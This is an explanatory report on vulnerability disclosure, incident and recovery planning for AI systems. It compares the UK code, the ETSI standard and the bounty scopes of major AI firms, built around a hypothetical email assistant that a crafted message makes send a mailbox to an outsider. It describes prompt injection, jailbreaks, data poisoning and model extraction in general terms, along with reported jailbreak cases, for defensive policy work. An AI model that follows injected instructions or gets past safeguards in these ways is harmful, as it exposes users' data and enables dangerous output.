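# Published vulnerability disclosure policies for AI systems and how they connect to incident management

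## What a disclosure policy, an incident plan and a recovery plan are

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a public document in which the owner of a computer system tells outsiders how to report a flaw, what testing they may do and what the owner will do in return. Software companies have published such policies for many years. Governments and standards bodies now ask companies that make or run AI systems to do the same, and to prepare two other documents. An incident management plan sets out how the owner will detect, contain, investigate and communicate about an event in which something has gone wrong. A recovery plan sets out how the owner will return the system to a known good state, meaning an earlier version of the model, data, prompts and settings that the owner trusts.

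The disclosure policy is for outsiders, such as security researchers, customers, engineers at other firms and users who notice something odd. It has to be public so that they can find out how to report a problem. The incident plan is for the owner's security staff, engineers, lawyers and press office. Most of it stays inside the company because an attacker could use details such as who can shut down which systems. The recovery plan has a narrower readership, mainly the engineers who keep the system running. Customers and suppliers may see parts of the incident and recovery plans, usually through their contracts.

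A hypothetical company sells an AI email assistant built on another firm's language model. A security researcher reports to the company that a crafted message makes the assistant send the contents of the user's mailbox to an outsider. The company does not yet know whether anyone has used this attack against a customer.

The researcher has found a case of prompt injection, in which text placed in a model's input, often by a third party, makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. In a technical report, the European standards body ETSI (2025) warns that apps like this one, which summarise documents, may be open to indirect prompt injection, where the instructions are hidden in the document and the user never sees them. It advises developers to make sure that whoever runs the app knows about this risk. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the user is the attacker and finds an input that gets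 the model to produce output its safeguards should block.

A flaw, in the broad sense, is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that lets someone violate its safety, security or use policies. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to break the system's security. An incident is an event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has actually occurred. If a researcher reports that a company's AI system could be made to send customers' mail to strangers, the report describes a vulnerability. If the company then finds in its logs that a stranger has already received a customer's mail, it also has an incident and follows its incident plan.

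For ordinary software, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) firmly separates vulnerability reports from incidents. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* tells organisations that receive an unexpected report, "You are not under attack, and this is not a cyber incident." This is sound as a first reaction, and it stops a nervous company from treating a helpful reporter as an attacker. The advice is incomplete, though, because a report is sometimes the first sign of an attack that has already happened.

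### The provisions in the UK code and the European standard

Under provision 6.4 of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers and operators of AI systems "shall implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". Under provision 6.5, they "shall create, test and maintain" both "an AI system incident management plan and an AI system recovery plan". The European standard EN 304 223, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), repeats both sentences word for word as provisions 5.2.2-4 and 5.2.2-5.

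In standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" something that is merely possible. The UK government adopted these terms but defined "shall" as a requirement for the voluntary Code, so the Code requires a disclosure policy only from companies that claim to follow it. Ignoring the Code does not break the law, although other texts impose legal duties to report some flaws and incidents to authorities.

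A European standard is also voluntary unless a law or a contract makes it binding, but it carries more weight than a national code. Several national standards organisations reviewed and approved this one, according to TelecomTV's *ETSI issues standard for AI model security*. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and set 30 September 2026 as the deadline for national bodies to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standard. In January 2026 the trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that a specification for assessing conformity was in development and that the British government would soon update its code to match. As of May 2026 the government's landing page for the code showed no update, but the delay does not affect these two provisions.

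Both texts apply the two provisions to developers and system operators. A developer creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator deploys one within its own infrastructure, and ETSI also includes whoever maintains it. One firm can be both, like the email company, which built a product around the model and runs that product for customers. Its supplier is a developer. The code excludes academics whose systems will never go into use, and probably also firms that only resell models and components.

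The email case shows why covering only one of the two roles would not be enough. The weakness may lie in the model, which only the supplier can retrain, or in the permission that lets the assistant send mail without asking the user, which only the email company can change. The researcher cannot tell which from outside, and will write to whichever firm has an address for reports. If the email company receives the report, that is inbound disclosure, because the report is about its own system. If it passes the finding on to the supplier, that is outbound disclosure, because the report is about someone else's system. Information also has to flow the other way. Under provision 3.2 of the code, developers shall tell operators about threats they cannot resolve, and operators shall pass this on to end-users.

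Neither text defines "clear and accessible", lists what a policy has to contain, or connects the two provisions. Provision 6.5 does not require a company to open its incident plan when a report received under 6.4 points to an attack. Provision 12.1 comes closest to connecting them, since it requires operators to log system and user actions to help investigate incidents and fix vulnerabilities. Without such logs, the email company could confirm that the trick works but not know whether anyone had used it.

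System operators are required to have disaster recovery plans tailored to attacks aimed at AI systems (5.3), but ensuring that they can restore a known good state, the central step of recovery, is only a recommendation (5.3.1). Developers and operators should also support users and other affected people during and after a cyber security incident, and should write the process for doing so into their contracts with users (10.3). If they rely on a cloud provider, their contract with it should support all of these measures (6.6).

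### What the implementation guide suggests

The British government commissioned a companion guide, *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, from John Sotiropoulos, a security architect at the software firm Kainos. Government and NCSC officials reviewed each draft. The guide works through every provision for four example organisations. The first builds a chatbot on another firm's large language model, which it reaches through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. The email company is most like this one. The second is a mid-size software company that further trains an openly available model to detect fraud. The third sells access to its own language model, and the fourth is a small organisation that develops an open-access model for a special use such as legal work. Some of the suggestions concern data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious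 material in a model's training data.

| Organisation | Disclosure policy (6.4) | Incident and recovery plans (6.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot app on another firm's model | Write a policy with the NCSC toolkit | For jailbreaks and other hostile inputs, isolate the malicious queries and update input checks. If the model fails or becomes unreliable, switch to a backup provider or a local model, or else to pre-written replies |
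| Fraud detection | Comply with the standard ISO/IEC 29147 | Investigate after a 20% spike in fraud signals, isolate recent training data, return to an earlier model, notify teams and add validation checks |
| Language model provider | Much the same as for fraud detection | Plan for jailbreaking, misuse and overload: restrict access for a time, deploy a backup model, audit usage |
| Small organisation with an open-access model | Put a policy on the website with a contact email for AI vulnerabilities and a promise to respond within 48 hours | When the community reports data poisoning, halt contributions, check the datasets, return to an earlier version and test it before release |

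The middle column covers ordinary software practice, while the right-hand column is about AI. Two of the incident plans deal with jailbreaking, but none of the suggested policies invites reports of jailbreaks, and Sotiropoulos treats misuse of AI systems as mostly outside the guide's scope. A company that copied the examples could be ready to handle a jailbreak but have no stated way of hearing about one. The response begins with a report from outside only in the last row.

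Switching to a backup model, the measure in the first row, is a good answer to an outage, but it helps the email company less against a crafted message, which the second model may well follow too. Under provision 5.3, Sotiropoulos makes a better suggestion, that a chatbot hit by prompt injection should have a way to disable automated responses temporarily while staff restore the system. For the email assistant, this means switching off its ability to send. According to the guide, a company cannot always restore a known good state and may have to train a new model, which may be why 5.3.1 is only a recommendation.

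The guide and the NCSC also differ on deadlines. Under the guide, a policy should state timelines for both acknowledgement and resolution. The NCSC, whose toolkit the guide recommends, tells organisations that they need not commit to timescales once they have decided on a course of action. The NCSC's position is more prudent for AI, because a company controls how quickly it acknowledges a report but may not know how long a model will remain vulnerable to hostile text.

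### How software companies handle a reported vulnerability

The established practice is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a vulnerability privately and allows time for a fix before anyone publishes it. Two international standards describe this practice. ISO/IEC 29147 covers how an organisation receives reports and publishes information about remedies. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the internal work, from investigating a report to releasing a fix.

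Disclosure starts with a private report, but the finder often doesn't know where to send it. Many organisations therefore keep a file called security.txt at a standard address on their website, with a contact, a link to the policy and an expiry date for the details. The NCSC recommends an expiry date less than a year away. The NCSC's model report form requires only the product or address affected, a description of the vulnerability and the steps to reproduce it. The finder's name is optional.

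Next, the organisation acknowledges the report and thanks the finder. It gives the report a reference number and passes it to someone responsible for the product or, if a third party manages the product, discusses it with them. The NCSC advises against pressing the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement, reasoning that the finder simply wants the problem fixed.

The next step is triage, which means checking the report, rating its severity and deciding who acts on it. In larger companies, this is the job of a product security incident response team, a standing group that handles vulnerabilities in the company's products. Staff follow the finder's steps to see whether they get the same result. Many teams then rate the vulnerability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public method that gives a score from 0 to 10 based on factors such as how difficult the attack is and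 how much damage it could do. Some reports go no further than triage because they are duplicates or spam, fall outside the policy's scope, or describe something the organisation has decided not to fix.

Engineers write a fix. If they cannot remove the vulnerability, they look for a mitigation, a change that makes it harder to exploit or less harmful. Meanwhile, those who know about the vulnerability observe an embargo, a period in which they agree not to publish it. The organisation sends the finder occasional updates and may ask for a retest once the fix is ready.

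Before the embargo ends, the vulnerability usually gets a CVE identifier, its number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that people discussing it know they mean the same one. The organisation also drafts an advisory, a short notice of which versions are affected and what users should do. Finally, it publishes the advisory and the fix together, often thanking the finder, who may then publish a fuller account.

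All this depends on three things that are usually true of ordinary software. The same input gives the same result, so staff can confirm a report by repeating it. A patch, once installed, removes the problem for good. The firm that receives the report can normally change the code. The email company cannot rely on any of these. Its assistant may follow the instructions in the crafted message on one attempt but not on the next, a filter that stops this message may let through a reworded one, and the model belongs to someone else.

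### The parts of a complete policy

*Disclosure Policy Resources*, a guide from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that ISO/IEC 29147 divides the elements of a policy into required, recommended and optional. The NCSC's minimum covers how to make contact, how to do so securely, what to put in a report, what the finder should expect, and what the finder may and may not do. A complete policy covers somewhat more, and companies vary in how much of it they publish. One working example is *Vulnerability Reporting Service*, the policy of the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), which accepts reports about British government systems when the finder has been unable to reach the owner. The policy follows the NCSC's template closely and takes only a few minutes to read.

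- Contact. The policy gives a web form or a dedicated address that reaches the people who can act. The NCSC prefers a secure form, and wants it to accept anonymous reports.
- Scope. This part names the products that the policy covers and the kinds of flaw that count. GC3 turns away reports of weaknesses that nobody could exploit. The email company has to decide here whether it wants to hear about prompt injection at all, and about jailbreaks.
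- Allowed and forbidden testing. GC3 forbids finders to change data, overwhelm a service with requests, use destructive scanning tools, deceive staff or look at more data than they need. The email company would have reason to add that researchers should attack only mailboxes of their own.
- Safe harbour. This is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within the rules, and not to suspend their accounts. GC3 stops short of it. If a third party takes legal action against a finder who kept to the policy, GC3 "can take steps" to make that compliance known, which is a good deal less than a promise.
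- Contents of a report. GC3 asks where the vulnerability is, what type it is and how to reproduce it, with a demonstration that does no damage.
- Response times. GC3 undertakes to respond within five working days and aims to finish triage within ten. It sets no date for a fix, and asks finders not to enquire more than once every 14 days.
- Rewards, if any. A programme that pays for valid reports is a bug bounty. An owner that does not pay should be open about it, as GC3 is, so that nobody does the work in the expectation of money.
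- Publication terms. These settle who may publish what, and when. GC3 welcomes requests to disclose once the problem is solved, and asks finders to coordinate the release. It names no date after which a finder may publish regardless, so a researcher whose report stalls has no permitted way of making it public.

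## Deciding which flaws the policy covers

A company writing a disclosure policy first has to decide whether to limit it to security breaches, as software companies generally do, or also invite reports of unsafe, biased or false output. The UK code and the European standard leave this choice open. Researchers whose findings are out of scope may get no payment and perhaps no reply.

AI flaws fall roughly into three groups.

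- Breaches of the surrounding system. Most of an AI product is ordinary software, such as a login page, a database and the code that passes text to the model. If the email company's database shows one customer another customer's mail, the model plays no part in it.
- Attacks on the model. The researcher's crafted message, a prompt injection, belongs here. An attacker may also poison the training data, for instance so that a spam filter learns to trust the attacker's messages. In model extraction, the attacker collects enough of a model's answers to build a copy of it.
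- Harmful or wrong output. A customer may use a jailbreak to get the assistant to write a blackmail letter. With no attacker at all, the assistant may invent a meeting that nobody arranged, which is a hallucination, or rank mail from people with foreign names as less important.

The CVE catalogue has included attacks on models for some years. According to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), the first identifier for a problem caused by a machine learning model went to a product of the email security firm Proofpoint. An attacker with enough sample messages and the scores the product gave them could build a working copy of its model. The mitigation was to release less information.

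The groups overlap. A prompt injection attacks the model, but it may leak a mailbox, which is a security breach, or only produce a misleading summary, which is wrong output. Much of the disagreement about scope is over whether a company should classify such a report by its cause or its result.

### Whether AI flaws need a process of their own

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied existing disclosure policies to a set of typical machine learning vulnerabilities and found four differences from ordinary software. Patches often fix a vulnerability only partly, and may be expensive or make the system perform worse. Because vendors may be unable or unwilling to patch, many systems may be inherently vulnerable. A system that adapts to its user can have a vulnerability that other users' copies don't have. Finally, demonstrations of attacks tend to be brittle and to do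 less damage in the real world than in the laboratory. CSET concluded that disclosures should prioritise mitigations over patches, and should inform users as well as vendors, since users will have to make more security decisions.

The point about patches has held up well, but the point about brittle attacks has not. CSET had in mind obstacles such as changing light, noisy transmission and redundant sensors, which hinder attacks on cameras more than attacks made of text. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper manages research at the AI safety training programme MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests,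 in two of four leading models.

The four differences CSET lists all concern the nature of a vulnerability and what a company can do about it. They are good reasons to expect slower and less complete fixes, but they don't explain why a policy should accept reports of biased or false output. Cattell and colleagues make the argument for accepting those reports.

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker can use it to read what should be private, change what should stay the same, or stop the service from working. A report that a hiring model treats one group unfairly does not fit this definition. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose "coordinated flaw disclosure", in which a flaw is any unexpected behaviour outside the vendor's stated intent and scope for the model. This is narrower than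 the usual sense of "flaw" because it depends on what the vendor has written.

1. The vendor publishes a model card, a document that describes a model, or a system card for the whole product. Under "intent" it explains what the system is for, with measurable targets where possible. A malware detector's card might promise a false positive rate of 0.001. Under "scope" it gives the system's limits, including known problems that it cannot or will not fix within a year.
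2. The finder sends samples of input and output and argues that they contradict the card.
3. The vendor checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the card. It can reject the report as out of scope or statistically weak, or ask for more data.
4. A finder whose report the vendor rejects can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine confidential data that the vendor would not show the finder.
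5. The vendor keeps the samples from accepted reports and runs them again on later versions, in case the flaw comes back.

The samples matter because people expect a machine learning system to make some mistakes. A spam filter that misses one message is working normally, and even thousands of missed messages may need only an update to the training data. But a repeatable way to get past the filter is worth reporting. Some outputs are so unacceptable that a single case is enough to justify a report.

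General-purpose models have no fixed list of uses, so Cattell and colleagues add a "common use" clause. Once a set share of users adopts a use the vendor did not plan for, the vendor adds it to the model card and accepts reports about it. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the whole process at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2024, with detailed model cards, statistically valid reports and independent experts to settle disputes.

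The weakness of this approach is that vendors write the document they are judged against, so if a vendor promises little, few problems will count as flaws. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that the French company Mistral released for others to build on, with a model card too sparse for their process. The panel and the common-use clause would help, but only with vendors that agree to them. A small firm would struggle to set up a panel, but it could easily write the statement of intent. If the email company states that its assistant sends mail only on the user's instructions, then sending a mailbox to a stranger is clearly a flaw.

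The opposing view is that only the outcome matters, so a data leak is a vulnerability whether it began with a database error or a sentence in an email. Large companies mostly follow this view. OpenAI's policy on assigning CVE identifiers (2025) covers problems that could reasonably compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. Google's first scope table for AI (2023) was similar. A prompt injection was in scope if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account, or if it affected a tool whose answers fed into decisions about users. Extracting a model's hidden starting instructions was in scope only if they contained sensitive information. Jailbreaks in the user's own session were out of scope.

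Sorting by outcome saves work. Staff can accept a report of leaked mail before they know whether the model, the prompt or the database caused the leak, then handle it through a process that software companies already have.

Both approaches would normally cover the flaw shown by the researcher's crafted message. The outcome rule covers it because customers' mail is no longer confidential, and the other approach covers it because the assistant has done something no email assistant is for. But the second approach could exclude the flaw if the company's card listed prompt injection as a known limitation, which Cattell and colleagues would allow for a language model without protections. The outcome rule would still cover it, and in that respect it protects customers better.

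OpenAI's test and coordinated flaw disclosure can classify a jailbreak differently. Suppose a customer gets the assistant to write instructions for making a weapon. No private data leaks and the service keeps running, so this isn't a vulnerability under OpenAI's test. Coordinated flaw disclosure would count it as a flaw if the card promised that the assistant would refuse such requests. The outcome test does badly here, since a weapon could do far more harm than a leaked mailbox. It misses that harm because the short list of outcomes that companies use covers only harm to the system, its owner and its users.

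Barton-Cooper and Gleave would fix this by extending coordinated vulnerability disclosure to jailbreaks. They agree with Cattell and colleagues that companies should accept more kinds of report, but see less need for a new process. Their position seems more practical for a company writing its first policy. The company can sort security reports by their outcome and add a second route for reports of harmful output, with a separate test of how serious the harm is.

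### What the large AI companies accept

The large companies' policies have nearly the same scope. They cover flaws that let an attacker harm another user or get into the company's systems, and exclude most of what users can make a model produce in their own sessions.

Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced Google's dedicated AI reward programme in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes it in more detail. OpenAI has long run a security bounty, and in March 2026 it added a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's main texts are its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, and the rules of its public bounty, from May 2026.

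| Programme | In scope | Out of scope | Separate channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, AI rewards | Attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information or steal a model's parameters | Jailbreaks and other problems of content | Feedback function in each product |
| OpenAI, security bounty | Vulnerabilities in its systems, and model output only if it has a verifiable effect on security | Jailbreaks, hallucinations | Form for reporting model behaviour |
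| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | Prompt injection by a third party, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of company information, ways round account restrictions | Jailbreaks, general bypasses of content policy | Private campaigns on particular harms |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations | Email address for safety issues, and two programmes for particular kinds of jailbreak |

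Press reports disagree about whether Google accepts reports of prompt injection. SecurityWeek lists it as excluded, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it as covered. Google probably judges each report by the effect on a victim. OODA Loop's example of what Google wants reported is an earlier flaw in which a poisoned calendar event could open smart shutters and turn off the lights. If so, a message that empties a mailbox would also qualify, and SecurityWeek puts the top reward for leaks of sensitive data at $15,000. A policy that excludes "prompt injection" by name may turn away the most serious reports, so it is safer to name the outcomes.

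Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that Google sends complaints about content to its feedback function because the function records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. That is a good reason when the complaint is about one bad answer, but a poor one when somebody has found a technique that works on many questions. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback function, they could label a response as unsafe but could not describe the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement.

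OpenAI gives a different reason in its security bounty rules, arguing that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The same is true of prompt injection, but OpenAI's newer Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of third-party text that hijacks a victim's agent (an AI system that carries out tasks for its user) if the attack works at least half the time. Whether engineers can fix a flaw therefore does not fully explain why it is covered or excluded. Most accepted reports, unlike most excluded ones, involve harm to the company or to someone other than the person typing.

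Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise as well, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They also suspect that companies fear liability, because a record of a known risk could help someone suing them. This is plausible, but they offer no case in which this fear decided a company's rules.

The Safety Bug Bounty has two features that a smaller company could copy. OpenAI's safety and security teams can move reports between their programmes, so a finder who picks the wrong one does not have to start again. OpenAI also considers flaws outside the listed categories if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy. The whole programme focuses on flaws with specific remedies. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI wants to reward bug fixes and cannot pay for general product improvements.

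OpenAI does accept jailbreak reports in its private campaigns. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applicants to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten of OpenAI's questions on biological and chemical safety.

Anthropic's policies are harder to follow. The rules of its public bounty exclude jailbreaks and give an email address for reporting them, but its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives a different address. Neither document mentions prompt injection by name, so a researcher who found the crafted message in an Anthropic product would have to guess whether it was a code vulnerability, which is in scope, or an issue with the model's responses, which is not.

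Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which it edits files without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Under its bounty rules, Anthropic holds the user who turns this mode on responsible and does not count the behaviour as a vulnerability. The email company should not treat customers who let the assistant send mail without asking in the same way, because that would put the researcher's finding out of scope, and few people who switch on an email feature can judge the risk as a programmer might.

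Anthropic also runs two programmes for jailbreaks. The *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that yields detailed information on biological threats. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The other programme, a channel on the bounty platform HackerOne, accepts jailbreaks that get Anthropic's model Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can use this channel without signing such an agreement, though it does not pay. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since a cyber jailbreak had reportedly led the US government to suspend access to Fable 5 within days of its launch.

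Cattell and colleagues reported in 2024 that Microsoft's AI bounty excluded prompt injections unless they gave access to other users' privileged information. Microsoft has since extended its bounties to all its products and to third-party code, according to ITPro. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks and other content issues from their programmes. SpaceXAI directs such reports to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to that address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

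### Advice from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute

British officials have been more open to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks. The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, wrote a joint post, which AISI lists as *From bugs to bypasses* and dates to 2 September 2025. The post uses the term "safeguard bypasses" and builds on the NCSC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*. According to Professional Security, it also draws on AISI's experience of judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

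Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the post welcomed the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had recently launched. The post recommended a clearly defined scope, so that participants know what counts as success, and reports that are easy to track and reproduce. It also said developers should review their own system and address the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders. If the email company doesn't first try crafted messages on its assistant, it will receive many reports of flaws it could easily have found itself.

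The two bodies warned that a programme does not by itself make a model safer, and that checking and managing the reports could take a great deal of work. They left open how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will run. The email company's supplier faces this difficulty, because it may not know that a customer has given its model permission to send mail.

The warning about workload has since proved correct, even for ordinary software. In October 2026 Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty for open-source software. Automated submissions had risen sharply and most were invalid, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026). A small company has far fewer people to read reports, so if it invites customers to report every wrong answer as a flaw, it may overlook the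 message about the leaking mailbox. It is better off promising a reply to fewer kinds of report and collecting everyday errors through a button in the product.

### Who should receive the report

The fault behind a report may lie in the model, the application or a connected tool, such as a calendar service. Large companies leave much of the work of locating the fault to the finder, who usually cannot tell from outside where it lies. Anthropic excludes systems that third parties run, even those under an Anthropic web domain, and asks anyone whose finding affects several AI services to report it to each company separately. OpenAI's safety programme is broader. SecurityWeek reports that it accepts vulnerabilities in connectors, which link OpenAI's products to outside services, if someone could abuse them to cause material harm. The programme also covers integrations that use MCP, a common standard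 for connecting models to tools, but requires testers to respect the terms of any third party involved.

The email company should accept every report about its assistant, wherever the fault turns out to be. It knows what the assistant is allowed to do, and it can act before anyone has found the cause by stopping the assistant from sending email or disconnecting a tool. It should then pass the report to whoever can fix the faulty part.

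- If the application is at fault, the report stays with the email company.
- If the model follows hidden instructions in other products as well, the supplier needs the report, because its other customers are probably exposed too.
- If the calendar service returns a stranger's appointments, its maker has to repair it.

The crafted message is probably a matter for both the email company and the supplier. The supplier may reply that prompt injection is a known limitation of its model and outside its scope. That can be a reasonable answer, but the email company may still have a vulnerability. Cattell and colleagues give the example of hate speech, which may be listed in a model's card as a possible output, while the card for the whole system lists a filter that will block it. If the filter fails, the flaw is in the system.

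Passing on a report shares the finder's work, so the policy should tell finders in advance that this may happen. Finders agree to this sharing when they submit a report under Anthropic's bounty rules. The email company should also leave finders free to contact the supplier themselves. Anthropic promises never to restrict finders from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it unclear whether the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's jailbreak bounties allow a participant to warn a second company affected by the same jailbreak.

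### A scope table for the email assistant

The email company could publish the table below in its policy. "Security" is its main address for reports, and "safety" is a second address for harmful output. The same staff read both and can move a report from one to the other. "Feedback" is a button in the product, and the company doesn't promise to reply to messages sent through it.

| What the finder reports | Route | Who has to act |
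|---|---|---|
| One customer can read another customer's mail | Security | Email company |
| A message makes the assistant send mailbox contents to an outsider | Security | Email company, and the supplier if the model is at fault |
| A message makes the assistant delete mail or change settings | Security | Email company, and the supplier if the model is at fault |
| A message makes a summary show false payment details or hide a warning | Security, because the user may act on it | Email company |
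| A message makes a summary clumsy or incomplete, with no likely harm | Feedback | Email company |
| The assistant reveals its hidden instructions | Security if they contain passwords or personal data, otherwise feedback | Email company |
| Someone has poisoned data used to train the spam filter or the model | Security | Email company for the filter, supplier for the model |
| Someone can copy the model through the assistant | Security | Supplier, with the email company limiting access |
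| A connected calendar returns another person's appointments | Security | Maker of the calendar service, with the email company disconnecting it meanwhile |
| A jailbreak yields detailed help with weapons, cyberattacks or fraud | Safety | Supplier and email company |
| A jailbreak yields rude language or facts that any search engine would find | Out of scope | Nobody |
| The assistant regularly ranks mail from one group of people lower | Safety, with a set of examples | Email company, and the supplier if the model is at fault |
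| The assistant gets a date wrong or invents a meeting | Feedback, or safety if it happens repeatedly and could cause harm | Email company |

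## Receiving reports and protecting the people who send them

The researcher who made the email assistant send out the contents of a mailbox now has to find someone to tell. A company needs at least an email address for security reports and a security.txt file, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers. The bulletin summarises cases that the journalist Zack Whittaker collected, including one at Home Depot, in which people who had found a flaw could not reach the company and went to the press. The press coverage damaged the companies' reputations more than the flaws did.

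AI companies usually have an address for reports, but the people who find flaws often don't know it. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *FLARE-AI* that many AI researchers had not heard of the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that even more had not heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Developers often add to the confusion by having two or three addresses for different kinds of report. Many jailbreaks end up on social media.

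The email company should take security and safety reports through a single form on one web page and put them all in one queue. The security.txt file should point to that page, and so should the assistant's help menu, because a customer who notices something odd is unlikely to look for security.txt. The company should also keep an email address open for reports that don't fit the form. Some finders will still write to customer support or sales, so staff there need a standing instruction to forward anything that looks like a flaw, without asking the sender to resubmit it.

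Other reports will reach the wrong company. If a report concerns only the supplier's model or the calendar service, the email company should tell the finder so within days and offer to pass it on. GitHub, the code-hosting company, has useful wording for this in its bounty terms. GitHub gives a third party the finder's name or contact details only with the finder's written permission, and shares the details of the report only once the third party has committed not to sue.

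The finder also needs to know when to expect an answer. An automatic receipt with a reference number is useful, but it does not show that anybody has read the report, as Barton-Cooper found after writing to SpaceXAI about a chemical weapons jailbreak. A small company could reasonably promise the following:

- a reply from a person within two working days
- a decision on whether it accepts the report within ten working days
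- an update every two weeks until the case is closed
- no fixed date for a repair, for the reasons the NCSC gives

A report of an attack that has already happened should skip this timetable and go straight to whoever is on call for incidents.

### What existing forms ask for

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. Four belong to AI developers (one at Anthropic, one at Google and two at OpenAI). The rest include systems run by CERT/CC and the US cyber security agency CISA, as well as public databases of AI failures such as the AI Incident Database. The OECD's system is a framework that some governments use among themselves, and it has no public form yet.

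The forms differ enormously in length. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, while the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has 53. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. Nine offer some way of making a report public, and 8 coordinate with other organisations. The survey identified five problems:

1. Finders do not know which channels exist, or what will happen to a report after they send it.
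2. Scope is hard to work out, and each organisation classifies flaws and harms in its own way. Google, for example, defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts three of them in its bounty.
3. Forms leave out details that staff need for triage. Most ask for the name of the model and little else about it.
4. Reports tend to stay where they arrive. The survey found little evidence that AI developers share them with competitors whose models may have the same flaw, so a conscientious finder has to fill in one form after another.
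5. Few forms give guidance on material that is illegal even to possess.

Between June and August 2025, the FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers. Others came from coordination bodies, incident databases, child safety groups and bounty platforms. Security researchers tested early versions of a new form by reporting real flaws they had already found.

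The main disagreement was over how long the reporting form should be. Finders wanted a short form and said that a long one would put people off. The organisations that receive reports wanted more detail so that they wouldn't have to write back and ask for it. But the number of compulsory questions matters more than the length of the form. MITRE requires only 15 of its 53 fields, while CISA has fewer fields in total but requires 18 to 20.

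The experts all had a professional interest in AI flaws, so the consultation is weak evidence about ordinary users. That matters to the email company, since many of its reports will come from customers who have never heard of prompt injection.

### What a report about an AI system has to contain

The NCSC's short report form works for software because everyone with the same version has much the same program. An AI model's name identifies a system much less precisely. The FLARE-AI paper gives the example of Claude, which comes in several families and versions, with or without extended thinking, and is available through Anthropic's website, an API or another firm's products. A trick may work on only one of these combinations.

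The finder often cannot supply this information. A user of the email assistant cannot see which model version answered, but the company can look it up if it knows the time of the conversation and the account. Developers in the consultation wanted something better than a text box, such as a link generated by the product that identifies the session. A "report this conversation" button that fills in the technical details would save both the email company and the finder a lot of work.

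The table shows what the email company should ask for, with answers that the researcher might give.

| Detail | Why staff need it | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Product and access route | The web app, phone app and API may have different settings | Summary feature in the web app |
| Model and version | Behaviour changes between versions | Unknown |
| Time and session | Staff can find the logs and look up the version | 3 November, 14:10 to 14:45, with a session link |
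| Connected tools and permissions | These determine what an attack can do | Calendar connected, sending without confirmation switched on |
| Full input | A paraphrase may not work, and part of the text may be invisible | The original message as a file, and the request "summarise my new mail" |
| Output and actions | The visible reply may look harmless | A normal summary, while 40 test messages went to a second address |
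| Number of attempts | The same input can give different results | 7 successes in 10 attempts, each in a new conversation |
| Expected behaviour | Staff may not agree that the result is wrong | The assistant should summarise the message and send nothing |
| Harm so far | An attack on a real customer is an incident | None known, own test mailbox only |
| Other recipients and plans to publish | Staff need to know how much time they have | Nobody else told, hopes to publish after a fix |

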